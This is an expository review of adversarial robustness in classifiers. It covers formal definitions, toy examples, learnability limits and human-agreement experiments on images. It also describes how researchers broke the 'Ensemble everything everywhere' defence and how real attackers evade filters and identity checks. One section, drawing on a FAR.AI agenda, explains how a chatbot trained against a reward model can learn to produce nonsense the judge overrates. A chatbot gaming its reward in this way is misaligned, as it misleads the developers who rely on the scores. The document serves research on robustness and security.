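Kamberov (2025), in *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, gives a reason to allow some doubt by asking whether a classifier can always give the same label to two inputs that people cannot tell apart. Suppose people miss differences in length below 2%, and a classifier sorts lines into "short" and "long". In a chain of lines from 100 mm to 200 mm, each 1 mm longer than the last, nobody can tell neighbours apart. If the classifier calls the first line short and the last one long, it must give different labels to at least one pair of neighbours. Training cannot prevent this, but a strongly robust student can switch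 labels in the middle of the chain, where a person would not be sure of either label.

### Robustness against a particular attack

Ma and Ying also define a weaker property, robustness relative to an attack. An attack here is a rule that turns the original data, and sometimes the student too, into a family 𝒫 of altered data distributions. The student passes if

$$\inf_{\nu\in\mathcal P}\ \Pr_{x\sim\nu}\big[\,S(x)=T(x)\ \big|\ T(x)\neq U\,\big] > 1-\eta .$$

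For each distribution *ν* in the family, the formula measures the share of inputs on which the student agrees with the teacher, counting only inputs where the teacher is sure. The lowest share must exceed 1 − *η*. If the attacker may use any distribution, this condition becomes strong adversarial robustness.

For an attack that turns each input into one altered copy, the formula gives an ordinary percentage. For the norm ball, Ma and Ying let the family contain every distribution whose inputs lie within the radius of the original data. The test is then all or nothing, because the family includes distributions that put all their weight on a single input. If the student makes even one mistake within the radius, its lowest share is zero. A graded score would have to pair each altered image with its own test image, as robust accuracy does.

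### Two examples on a square

Ma and Ying use two diagrams to show that norm-ball robustness and strong adversarial robustness do not imply each other. In the first, inputs are points (*x*₁, *x*₂) in a square that runs from −1 to 1 in both directions. The teacher uses only *x*₁ and answers *A* if it is at least 0.5, *B* if it is at most −0.5, and *U* in between. The training data fill only two corners of the square, one where both coordinates are at least 0.5 and one where both are at most −0.5. A student that places its boundary as far as possible from both groups will use the diagonal *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 0, which weights the two coordinates equally.

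The nearest training point is about 0.71 from the diagonal, so the student is ℓ2-robust at any smaller radius. But the teacher labels (0.6, −0.9) as *A*, while the student labels it *B* because the sum of its coordinates is negative. The student makes such mistakes in 12.5% of the region where the teacher is sure. They are all at least 1 away from the training data, so a norm-ball test with a radius below 1 would miss them.

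At a radius of 0.8, the usual score has the opposite fault. It counts an input as a failure if the attacker can push it across the diagonal, which is possible for about 3% of inputs, even though the teacher is unsure at every point the attacker can reach on the far side. The weaker test leaves those points out, so the student passes it.

In the second diagram, the two classes fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters of the square and meet at the centre. A student whose boundary runs through the centre, from lower left to upper right, agrees with the teacher wherever the teacher is sure. The student is not ℓ2-robust at any radius, because some inputs lie arbitrarily close to its boundary. The resulting loss can still be small. With evenly spread inputs and a diagonal boundary, the student fails on only 1% of inputs at a radius of 0.1.

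Ma and Ying think classes often touch in this way in real tasks, such as comparing the sizes of two objects. A person would probably be unsure which of two nearly equal objects is larger, which would leave a gap between the classes, but that gap could still be narrower than the radius.

### The effect of one unnecessary feature

Wang and colleagues had proposed a similar condition in 2016, under the name "strong-robust". They describe both the classifier *h* and the oracle *c* as extracting features from an input and then deciding from those features. With *d*c again the distance in the oracle's features, a classifier is strong-robust if

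$$\Pr\big[\,h(x)=h(x')\ \big|\ c(x)=c(x'),\ d_c(x,x')<\delta\,\big] > 1-\eta .$$

If two inputs are close in the oracle's features and have the same true label, the classifier must nearly always give them the same answer. That answer can be wrong, so a constant classifier passes. Wang and colleagues therefore treat accuracy as a separate requirement and distinguish four cases:

| Features the classifier extracts | Strong-robust? | Can be accurate? |
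|---|---|---|
| Exactly those the oracle uses | Yes | Yes |
| All those the oracle uses, and others | No | Yes |
| Only some of those the oracle uses | Yes | No |
| Some of those the oracle uses, and others | No | No |

According to the table, a single unnecessary feature is enough to make a classifier fail, however accurate it is. The attacker changes that feature, which the oracle ignores, until the classifier's answer changes. For the student with the diagonal boundary, moving a point from (0.6, 0.9) to (0.6, −0.9) changes the answer from *A* to *B*, even though it changes no feature that the teacher uses.

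The claim is too strong as stated, because a feature harms robustness only if it can affect the classifier's output. A classifier can extract a feature and give it no weight, and a constant classifier is strong-robust whatever features it extracts.

Even then, a student can meet Ma and Ying's definition. Suppose the student on the square answers *A* whenever *x*₁ + 0.4*x*₂ is positive. The teacher is sure only when *x*₁ is at least 0.5 away from zero, and *x*₂ cannot change the student's answer there because the second term never exceeds 0.4 in magnitude. But *x*₂ can change the answer at *x*₁ = 0.1, where the teacher is unsure. Wang and colleagues assume an oracle that is never unsure, so that change is a failure under their condition.

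Image classifiers seem to rely on features that people ignore. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a theory by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial examples arise from patterns that help predict the label but that small pixel changes can disrupt. Ordinary training teaches a classifier to use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people notice it. Wang and colleagues suggest that different networks learn similar unnecessary features, which would explain why an attack on one network often fools another.

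### Arguments for the goal

Strong adversarial robustness never penalises a classifier for agreeing with people. Like the error-region definition, it counts both sensitivity failures and invariance failures. A constant classifier fails on every class the teacher recognises except the one it always predicts.

Strong robustness also need not conflict with accuracy. The student must agree with the teacher on unaltered images too, so a strongly robust student labels all the clear ones correctly. Kamberov reaches a related result for classifiers whose only mistakes involve inputs that people cannot tell apart from others the classifier labels differently. For such a classifier, becoming more robust is the same as becoming more accurate. Both arguments, like Suggala and colleagues' theorem, concern ideal classifiers, so a real network might still lose clean accuracy.

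Because the definition uses no norm, it covers every kind of attack, including a faint change to every pixel, a rotated dog, a sticker on a road sign and an image made from scratch. But this breadth means that testing can disprove strong robustness, by finding an input on which the classifier confidently disagrees with a human teacher, but cannot confirm it. Nobody can formally certify a classifier's agreement with a human teacher either.

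*Adversarial Alignment* (2023) proposes a related goal for image networks. A network should withstand large changes, and an attack should succeed only by altering the parts of the object that people use to recognise it. Such an attack would probably affect people as well, which would make it less useful to the attacker. Under Ma and Ying's definition, an alteration that makes people confidently choose a new label is an attack only if the classifier does not also switch to that label.

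### Judges that other systems learn to please

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a research agenda from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Gleave makes a further argument that applies when developers use one model to train another. To train a chatbot, developers often collect people's ratings of its answers and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the chatbot so that the reward model gives its answers high scores.

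Suppose the reward model rates most answers as people would, but gives 9 out of 10 to a kind of nonsense that people would give 1. Training moves the chatbot towards whatever raises its score, so it may well learn to produce the nonsense. This can happen without anyone intending an attack, because the search for a higher score can find the reward model's mistakes just as PGD would. Gleave points out that reward models for language have given high scores to gibberish, and that developers therefore penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its starting point.

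Better average performance does not reliably remove such errors. Gleave's team trained an opponent to attack KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person. The opponent won 97% of its games against KataGo, though it was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

A commenter on the post objected that this kind of training doesn't need a robust reward model. If developers keep collecting ratings, people will notice the nonsense and rate it badly, and the next reward model will learn from those ratings. The reward model only has to be right about the answers the current chatbot gives. Weak robustness then lowers sample efficiency, so developers need more ratings to reach the same result. The commenter expected sample efficiency to keep improving as models grew. The objection assumes that the chatbot cannot fool its raters.

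In effect, the commenter is asking for Ma and Ying's weaker property, robustness relative to the attack that the chatbot's own training carries out. Gleave largely accepted this for the simple case but thought it could require a very large number of human ratings. If people have to correct most mistakes one at a time, that number might grow exponentially, whereas it might grow only linearly if the reward model generalised well. People also cannot correct answers that are too complex for them to judge.

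Complex answers are a problem for strong adversarial robustness too. When people are unsure about an answer, the definition doesn't limit the reward model's score, so training could push the chatbot towards such answers. A safe judge would have to detect these answers and avoid scoring them highly. Gleave considers a judge that outputs "I don't know" in such cases, and thinks it would be hard to build but perhaps easier than a fully robust one.

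### What labelled data leave out

Ma and Ying attribute adversarial examples to a lack of information. In the first diagram, *x*₁ and *x*₂ always have the same sign in the training data, so the labels cannot show which one the teacher uses, even with more data from the same two corners.

Gourdeau and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2019 for exact-in-the-ball risk, which requires a classifier to predict the true label at every point in the ball. Suppose the true label of a string of bits is either its first bit or its second bit, and the two are equal in every string the data generator produces. Both rules fit any sample perfectly. But if an attacker flips one of the two bits, the rules disagree, and any answer the classifier gives is wrong under one of them. If a coin toss decides which rule is true, the classifier's expected risk is at least 50%, however large the sample.

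This result extends to nearly every set of possible rules. No method can learn the true rule robustly from a reasonable number of examples for every possible data distribution, even if the attacker can flip only one bit. The only exceptions are sets that contain a single rule or two rules that disagree on every input.

Learning can also fail on evenly spread data. Suppose the true rule returns 1 only when 30 particular bits are all 1, and a rival rule does the same with 30 other bits. Each rule gives the label 1 to about one random string in a billion, so a million examples will almost certainly all be labeled 0. Yet an attacker who can flip 15 bits can change more than half of all strings into strings that the two rules label differently. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that rules of this type are learnable on such data if and only if the number of bits the attacker can flip grows no faster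 than the logarithm of the string's length.

Strong adversarial robustness requires agreement both inside and outside the ball, so these limits also apply to strong robustness, as long as the teacher is confident in the relevant labels.

### Passive and active teachers

A student can try to fill the gap by asking questions. Ma and Ying first consider a passive teacher, which only answers questions. In their example, the teacher labels a string 1 if it has an even number of ones in a hidden set of positions, and 0 otherwise. The hidden set always includes the first position. The training data contain only two strings of *d* bits, one with all zeros and one with a single 1 in the first position, so the student can learn their labels immediately. The attacker then tests the student on strings drawn uniformly from all 2ᵈ possibilities.

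The student can ask about any feature and learn, within a small tolerance, the share of strings on which both the feature and the label are 1. Asking about a single bit doesn't help if the hidden set has at least two positions. The answer is 25% whether or not the teacher uses that bit, because the other hidden bits are equally likely to make the total odd or even. The student can also guess the whole set and ask about its parity. The answer is 50% if the guess is exactly right and 25% if it is wrong in even one position, so a nearly correct guess gets the same answer as any other wrong guess. With 100 bits, there are about 6 × 10^29 possible sets.

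Ma and Ying build on an older theorem about parity functions to prove that no other choice of features solves the problem. The number of questions any method needs in the worst case grows faster than every polynomial in *d*.

An active teacher also explains how it decides. If the student knows that the teacher uses a parity function and can choose which strings to have labeled, *d* + 1 questions are enough to find the hidden set of positions in strings of *d* bits (101 questions for 100 bits). The student asks about the string of all zeros, then about each string with a single 1. If the string with its 1 in position 7 gets a different label from the all-zeros string, position 7 is in the hidden set.

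Ma and Ying conclude that an active teacher may be necessary, but the two theorems also differ in the kind of answers the teacher gives. The passive teacher gives approximate answers about features, while the active one gives exact labels for individual strings. Exact labels account for much of the difference, because the first theorem holds even for a method designed for parity functions. Gourdeau and colleagues note that anyone who knows the rule is a parity function can learn it exactly from the labels of as many strings as there are bits. Without that knowledge, exact labels are not enough, because any string the student has not asked about could have either label.

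Two small experiments give more direct support. In one, the teacher compares the first and last of 100 numbers, and a linear student trained on 2,000 examples gives some weight to all 100. An attacker can then change the student's answer by adjusting the 98 numbers that the teacher doesn't use. When Ma and Ying restricted the student to the two relevant numbers, it learned the weights −2.01 and 1.98. It still gets about 0.7% of all pairs wrong, in close comparisons such as 0.90 and 0.91. If the teacher's weights are also known to be whole numbers, the student's weights can be rounded to −2 and 2, and it then agrees with the teacher on every input.

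The other experiment used pictures of squares and discs. In the 1,000 training images, every square had a texture and no disc did. A network learned to classify by texture, and its accuracy fell towards zero when Ma and Ying put the texture on the discs instead. They then added a filter that removes fine texture, which in effect made the network use shape, and its accuracy on the swapped images rose almost to its accuracy on ordinary ones. The filter works because they knew which misleading pattern to remove, but nobody has a complete list of such patterns for photographs.

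### What the worst cases mean for images

Flipping any one of a parity function's hidden bits changes its label, but people relabeled an MNIST digit only after many pixels changed. So although the parity theorem shows that questions about features can fail completely, it gives little reason to expect this for images.

The example with two equal bits is much closer to real data. If two patterns always occur together in a dataset, the labels cannot show which one people rely on. Tramèr and colleagues' overly robust features, such as the number of bright pixels in an MNIST digit, are patterns of this kind. More images from the same source help only if some contain one pattern without the other.

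The impossibility proofs also require one method to succeed for every data distribution or every rule in a class, while an image classifier only has to learn one rule from one kind of data. A network's design and training bias it towards some patterns, and those biases could happen to match people's. Ma and Ying doubt that existing networks have the right biases, and suggest that people who label images should supply more than labels. *Adversarial Alignment* uses one such addition, maps of the parts of an image that people find important for recognising the object.

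Gourdeau and colleagues suspect that requiring correctness throughout even a small ball may be too strict without strong assumptions about the data. Strong adversarial robustness is stricter still, so it is more useful for deciding which answers count as mistakes than as a standard that a classifier must fully meet.

### Why a norm ball can still be a useful step

Limiting the attacker to a ball can make robust learning possible. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) studies a learning algorithm that can check whether its predictions match the true rule everywhere within a certain radius of any training example, and that receives a counterexample if they don't. When that radius equals the attacker's, the algorithm can robustly learn several types of rule under any data distribution.

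One of these types returns 1 only when certain bits have particular values. There are more than a million strings of 20 bits, but the proof implies that about 250 examples and at most 290 checks are enough to reduce the risk to 10% with 95% confidence.

If the radius of the check is even slightly smaller than the attacker's, the guarantee fails. Suppose every training example is a string of zeros and the attacker can flip three bits, but the check covers only two flips. One candidate rule returns 1 only when the first three bits are 1, and another returns 1 only when the first four are. Both return 0 on every input the check covers. If the attacker flips the first three bits, the rules give different answers, and the student cannot know which is right. Since strong adversarial robustness sets no limit on the attacker, the matching check would have to cover every possible image.

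Gourdeau and colleagues suggest that an attack that finds inputs where the classifier's label differs from the true rule's could replace the check, and they compare this to adversarial training. The comparison holds only where people would give the altered input the same label as the original, because these counterexamples come with the altered input's true label, while adversarial training keeps the original label.

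Starting near real photographs is also practical, because people can more often give those images a definite label. Gourdeau and colleagues recall an earlier experiment in which a learning program composed handwritten characters for people to label, and many looked meaningless to them. A student learns nothing about the correct label from an image in the unsure set. For images near a photograph, researchers can therefore replace the original labels with human ones and test one part of the larger goal. That test would still leave out harmless changes that are far from the original in pixel distance, such as slight rotations.

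## How close current classifiers come to human judgement

To test a classifier against human judgement on every possible image, researchers have to accept images from any source, including ones far from every photograph in the test set. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that would accept such images. Other researchers have since built images on which two classifiers disagree and asked people which classifier is right.

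### A contest without a norm ball

Brown and colleagues designed a contest around the simple task of telling pictures of birds from pictures of bicycles. People can do this reliably, and ordinary networks already can on ordinary pictures. A defender publishes a classifier that returns "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. Attackers can study its code and parameters and submit any image they like. If every human judge agrees that an image clearly shows a bird and the classifier returns "bicycle", the classifier is eliminated. The first classifier to remain undefeated for 90 days wins half the prize money, and the rest goes to attackers.

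Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* points out that this procedure lets attackers submit arbitrary images instead of slightly modified test images. But people have to look at every submission, so the rules limit each team to ten a day.

Because a classifier that always abstains would never make a mistake, each entry also had to label 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures without an error. The contest's standard is still weaker than strong adversarial robustness, which requires a classifier to agree with people on every image they are sure about. A classifier could win by abstaining on every picture that doesn't closely resemble an ordinary photograph.

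The organisers began with a warm-up of three fixed attacks. Two changed pixels, and the third rotated and shifted the picture. A copy of the leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, gives each classifier's accuracy at 80% coverage, which leaves out the fifth of the images on which the classifier is least confident. An ordinary ImageNet network scored 1.6% on its worst test. In December 2019, an entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scored 100% on every test.

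The main contest was due to begin once someone had beaten the warm-up attacks, but it appears never to have started. In May 2024 the project's repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, still listed the warm-up as under way. The perfect score is weak evidence about unrestricted attacks, because Brown and colleagues expected many entries to beat the fixed attacks without resisting others.

### Images on which two classifiers disagree

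If two classifiers confidently give an image different labels, at least one of them must disagree with people. Reznik and colleagues used this fact to search for mistakes. They took four robust ImageNet classifiers, all trained at a radius of 4/255, and eight classes that people rarely confuse, such as lion, race car and container ship. For each image they picked two classifiers, *f*₁ and *f*₂, assigned them different target classes, *A* and *B*, and looked for an image *x* that minimised

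$$-\log f_1(A\mid x)-\log f_2(B\mid x).$$

Here *f*₁(*A*|*x*) is the probability that the first classifier gives to class *A*. The sum is close to zero only if both classifiers are nearly certain of their own targets. If the first gives "lion" 90% and the second gives "race car" 80%, the sum is about 0.33. If both give their targets 99%, it is about 0.02.

Earlier researchers had searched for such images by adjusting pixels directly, but when both networks were robust, people often could not recognise the results. Reznik and colleagues instead adjusted the input to BigGAN, a network that generates pictures. An evolutionary algorithm tried 22 inputs at a time and shifted the next batch towards the most successful ones. All the final pictures contained object-like forms, though some were hard to describe. The set contained 1,008 images, three for each combination of six classifier pairs and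 56 ordered class pairs.

Sixty people recruited online labelled 168 images each, which gave ten human answers per image. They had no time limit, chose between the two target classes, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They could not answer "neither", so some must have picked the less unsuitable label when neither fit.

The table shows how often each classifier agreed with people on the images made to target it. The confidence score runs from −1 to 1 and gives more weight to answers that the person and the classifier were sure of.

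| Classifier | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Agreement with people | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% | 0.102 |
| ViT-B | 49.7% | 48.6% | 0.021 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% | 0.148 |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% | 0.074 |

On the same images, the majority answer of the other nine participants matched a person's own answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

### Why the four scores average 50%

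The experiment's design almost guarantees an average agreement of 50%. The two classifiers give each image different labels, such as "lion" and "race car", and each person has to choose one of the two. Every human answer therefore agrees with one classifier and disagrees with the other.

The average therefore doesn't measure how closely the classifiers match human judgement. Suppose two classifiers each disagreed with people on only one image in a million. The search would look for those rare images, so if the two were equally often at fault, both would still score 50%.

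None of the four classifiers stood out as closer to human judgement than its rivals, although their robust accuracies are up to 20 points apart. The two shares in each pair add up to 100%, but Reznik and colleagues argue that the design didn't force any particular classifier to score near 50%. To show this, they simulated participants who followed one classifier's preferences but disagreed with each other as much as real people did. That classifier then scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. With real participants, the most uneven split between two rivals was 57.9% to 42.1%, and no split differed reliably from an even one.

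Each classifier also makes confident mistakes on these images. When all ten participants gave the same answer, the classifiers agreed with them on only 45.3% to 54.5% of the images made to target those classifiers. A single such mistake shows that a classifier lacks strong adversarial robustness, provided that people would have chosen the same label if they had not been limited to two choices.

Both classifiers in a pair can have confidence scores above zero if each is surer when it agrees with people, so the scores have no fixed average. The two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, scored reliably but only slightly above zero.

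### Classifiers that had no part in making the images

Each of the four classifiers agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images made to target the other three. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust classifiers from RobustBench on all 1,008 images. These classifiers agreed with individual participants between 60.7% and 73.2% of the time, with an average of 67.3%, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

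These figures measure the gap better because the design doesn't force them to be 50%. Guessing would give 50%, and the 17 classifiers scored a little over halfway between that and the rate at which one person agrees with another. The classifiers agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, which suggests that they don't share a single non-human way of classifying these images.

Reznik and colleagues selected images on which robust classifiers disagree, so the 67.3% does not describe ordinary pictures. All 21 classifiers were trained to be robust, so the figure also does not show whether adversarial training helps or harms agreement with people. Among the 17, agreement had no reliable relationship with clean accuracy, robust accuracy or the number of parameters, though with so few classifiers a moderate relationship could have gone unnoticed.

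The failures are also consistent with the classifiers' leaderboard scores, which cover only small balls around photographs. Reznik and colleagues did not keep their images inside any such ball. They point out that norm-ball training does not directly teach a network where the boundaries between classes should lie outside the balls.

### Larger models and more data

Scaling up classifiers might be enough to bring them closer to human judgement. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The tests included colour changes, semi-transparent patterns laid over pictures, objects moved to new backgrounds, noise, blur, and paintings and sketches of the same classes. None of the alterations had a norm limit or required access to the model's gradients.

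The alterations overturned a smaller share of correct answers in models trained on more images, by about 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase. But larger models also tend to have more training data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the share fell by 12.5 points with ten times as many parameters and by only 0.5 points with ten times as much data.

They then covered pictures with a pattern of polygons and asked six people to sort them into ten ImageNet classes. Each person saw 25 images at each opacity tested. The table shows accuracy by the pattern's opacity, which is measured on a scale from 0 to 255.

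| | No pattern | Opacity 64 | Opacity 96 | Opacity 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-50, trained on similar patterns | 99.9% | 99.1% | 97.4% | 87.2% |
| DINOv2-B | 100.0% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 86.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B | 99.3% | 96.3% | 87.4% | 69.1% |
| ViT-B | 99.7% | 98.2% | 90.0% | 59.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 89.3% | 52.1% | 26.2% |

Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that people are more robust than the models. The table supports this only at the highest opacity, 128, since three networks beat people at opacity 64 and one did at 96. At 128, people made ten mistakes in 150 answers. The test also left out DINOv2-G, the most robust of the 36 models. On the full set of 1,000 classes, the same pattern at 128 turned 60.2% of DINOv2-B's correct answers into wrong ones but only 18.3% of DINOv2-G's, so DINOv2-G might well have matched people.

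Training on patterns of this kind raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 26.2% to 87.2%. The retrained network also worked well on new shapes and rotations, but it did worse when the patterns had unfamiliar colours. Near-human accuracy on one kind of alteration is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on other kinds, and an attacker who is allowed to use any image will look for a kind that was missing from the training data.

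The 36 models include several trained on images paired with text. The largest, PaliGemma, has 2.9 billion parameters, yet polygon patterns overturned 51% of its correct answers on average, compared with 22% for DINOv2-B, which has 87 million. PaliGemma normally answers in words, but Zimmerli and colleagues used only its internal features and trained a new classification layer on them. Their result doesn't show how the full model would describe a covered picture, and it may not hold for the far more capable vision-language models of late 2026. However, attacks on Qwen3-VL show that small changes can still mislead such models.

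### Whether human-like networks are harder to attack

Hoak, Li and McDaniel, in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, measured how human-like 144 networks are and checked whether the more human-like ones resist attacks better. Their 105 tests came from Brain-Score, a library that compares a network's internal activity with recordings from primate brains and its behaviour with people's, and also tests accuracy on ordinary and distorted images. They attacked each network with AutoAttack at ℓ∞ radii of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. The largest radius is a quarter of the usual ImageNet limit. They kept the radii small so that scores would differ between networks instead of falling to zero.

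Average similarity predicted little of the variation in robust accuracy. At the smallest radius, similarity to human behaviour accounted for about 6% of it and similarity to brain recordings for about 9%. At a radius of 1/255, these figures fell to nearly zero and 3%.

Some individual tests predicted robustness better. Networks were more robust if they responded to textures as an early visual area of the brain does, or if they went by an object's shape when its shape and texture pointed to different classes. The 105 tests and three radii give 315 correlations, of which about 16 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The pattern is more believable because several related tests agree, but it doesn't show that making a network more human-like would make it more robust. Some of the networks had undergone adversarial training, which could have changed both properties.

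Hoak and colleagues had to exclude seven networks whose first stage imitates the visual cortex, because AutoAttack could not run properly on them. They suspect earlier tests overestimated how robust these networks were. Weak tests also explain the early success of a defence modelled on the eye.

### Fort's multi-scale defence

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) set out to build a classifier that agrees with people even under deliberate attack. To mimic how people see an object through constant small eye movements and at varying sharpness, they give the classifier four copies of each image at resolutions from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4 pixels, with random noise, shifts and colour changes.

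The classifier also makes a prediction at several of its layers, because an attack that fools the final layer often leaves earlier layers responding to the original class. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It first adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class dominates. It then ranks each class's scores across the layers and uses, for example, the third-highest instead of the average, so an attacker gains little by fooling one layer completely.

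Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their classifier reached a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without adversarial training, close to the best classifiers at the time. They also found that attacks on it produced recognisable pictures of the target class instead of noise. They proposed that a model will be robust if attacks on it usually make sense to people.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the classifier using its published code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset. Their first version contained the programming error that Fort later described. The table gives the corrected results.

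| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further adjustments | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of two attack methods | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The defence had mostly hidden the direction in which an attack should move. Its random changes made the loss fluctuate, and CrossMax gave PGD little useful guidance. Replacing CrossMax with a simple average while preparing the attack removed much of this problem, and the resulting images also fooled the original classifier. Zhang and colleagues could not test the larger models behind the 72% figure or the adversarially trained versions because neither had been released.

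In some of the successful attacks, the added pattern looked like part of the new class, such as dog features on a cat, but in others it made no sense to a viewer. Robust networks often produce recognisable attack images, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that such images are not reliable evidence of robustness. ME-Net, an earlier defence, also produced recognisable changes despite having little robustness.

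### How large a region a network assigns to a class

An attack finds one mistake at a time. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tried to measure the whole set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. For "cat", this set contains every possible image that the network gives a "cat" probability above 90%.

They sampled the set by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network was confident enough. They then measured in how many directions the resulting images varied:

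$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the images can vary along 3,072 perpendicular directions, and each *λ*j is the variance along one of them. If the images vary equally in two directions and not at all in the others, *d* is 2. If the variance in one of the two directions is nine times that in the other, *d* is only about 1.2.

*d* is about 10 for the photographs in a CIFAR-10 class, but about 3,060 for the images that an ordinary network assigns to a class. Those images vary in nearly every possible direction and look like noise to people. The result is similar for CLIP at full resolution, where the images vary in more than 135,000 of 150,528 directions. Replacing the class name with a string of random letters also gives a similar result.

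Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, *d* fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust networks. A few of their classes had much lower values, such as 80 for deer in one network. Noise that Salvatore and colleagues adjusted towards those classes sometimes turned into a recognisable animal. Reznik and colleagues found no link between robustness and agreement with people, but this is compatible with the CIFAR-10 result because the 17 ImageNet classifiers were all fairly robust, while the CIFAR-10 networks range from no robustness to the top of the leaderboard.

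Salvatore and colleagues argue that the size of these sets explains adversarial examples. If the images that a network calls "cat" fill nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog has some of them close by. Consistent with this explanation, the nearest "cat" they could find was farther from random noise for networks with a lower *d*.

The two numbers in that test are not fully independent, because they come from the same search. If the search moves each noise image only slightly, the final images are still almost pure noise, which varies in every direction. A short distance therefore produces a high *d*.

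The comparison with people is also uneven because it sets everything a network would call a cat against a collection of cat photographs. People would also recognise drawings of cats, and cat photographs with faint noise added in any of the 3,072 directions. The set of images people would call cats must therefore be larger than the collection of photographs, though probably nowhere near as large as an ordinary network's set, since people don't see cats in noise.

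A classifier that labels noise as a cat can still have strong adversarial robustness, because people have no confident label for noise. It fails only if the images it labels as cats include some in which people clearly see something else. An attack that starts from a photograph of a dog tests for this.

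## What the choice means for classifiers in use

People attack classifiers in use to get something, such as free access to a boxing match or someone else's unemployment benefit. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) compares these attackers with the ones researchers assume when they test defences. In more than fifty papers, the attacker receives a random test image and may change it only within a norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that faces this kind of attacker.

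### What real attackers can do

They sorted attackers by the limits on what they can submit:

| Limit on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| The altered copy must look identical to the original | None found |
| The altered copy must keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match illegally |
| The input must look genuine | Wearing a disguise past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
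| The input must carry a certain content or payload | Spam, malware |
| No limit | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People watching an illegal stream don't mind if the picture is cropped or has a wide border, so the attacker doesn't need to hide the changes. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety can help, because a subtle attack is easier to deny and may go undetected for longer. But an attacker who can't succeed with an invisible change can try a visible one or start from a different image.

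Papers on small perturbations often give the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Both are easier than designing a subtle pattern, and both work in any light and from any angle.

Some attackers don't need to alter images. The leading CIFAR-10 model mislabels 6.32% of unaltered test images, so someone who can submit ordinary pictures will succeed about once in every 16 attempts. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and point out that defences make it easier if they lower accuracy on unaltered images.

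They also attacked the robust MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had published. Changing only background pixels reduced its accuracy to 0% while leaving the digits easy to read. They could also fool the network without knowing how it worked, by drawing a line at a random angle across a digit, which took a median of six attempts. These changes lie far outside the usual norm ball, and a ball large enough to include them would also include other digits.

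Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, adds that research on small perturbations can still be useful as basic research and may later affect security.

### What makes an answer right

When a platform screens uploads, the right answer depends on what viewers see. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who evade automatic copyright checks by cropping a video or filming it from a television screen. These uploaders need viewers to be able to follow the film, so an edit that makes it unrecognisable gains them nothing and is harmless even if the filter misses it. But if an edit adds banned content, like the gun edited into a harmless photograph, a filter that still passes the picture has failed.

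In malware detection, the correct label depends on what the program does. Malware authors can encrypt the harmful part of a program and randomise the code that decrypts it, so two copies can look very different and do the same damage. An edit that stops the program from doing damage is outside the threat model. Adding a harmful function to a safe program changes the correct label, even if the edit alters only a few bytes. Analysts can run the file to see what it does, although a program that stays inactive during the test may appear safe.

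Norm balls are a poor fit for network security. NIST's catalogue of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), cites two network security studies in which methods designed for continuous data, such as images, produced inputs that could not occur in practice.

Identity checks depend on who is physically there. Vassilev and colleagues report that the verification service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, made deepfakes or used pictures and videos of someone else. US prosecutors later said a New Jersey man had worn wigs to get fake driving licences verified in a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

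If a wig fools both the software and a human reviewer, the software's answer matches the reviewer's, but the wrong person still gets the money. The software has therefore failed even though the wig changed what people see, and scoring it against human labels would hide the failure. Gilmer and colleagues expect attackers who must get past both a camera and a guard to prefer a disguise that fools both.

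The same applies to an altered stop sign that drivers misread. Self-driving cars already need to cope with signs that have blown over or were never put up, and Gilmer and colleagues argue that the same safeguards would limit the damage from an attack.

### An invented moderation filter

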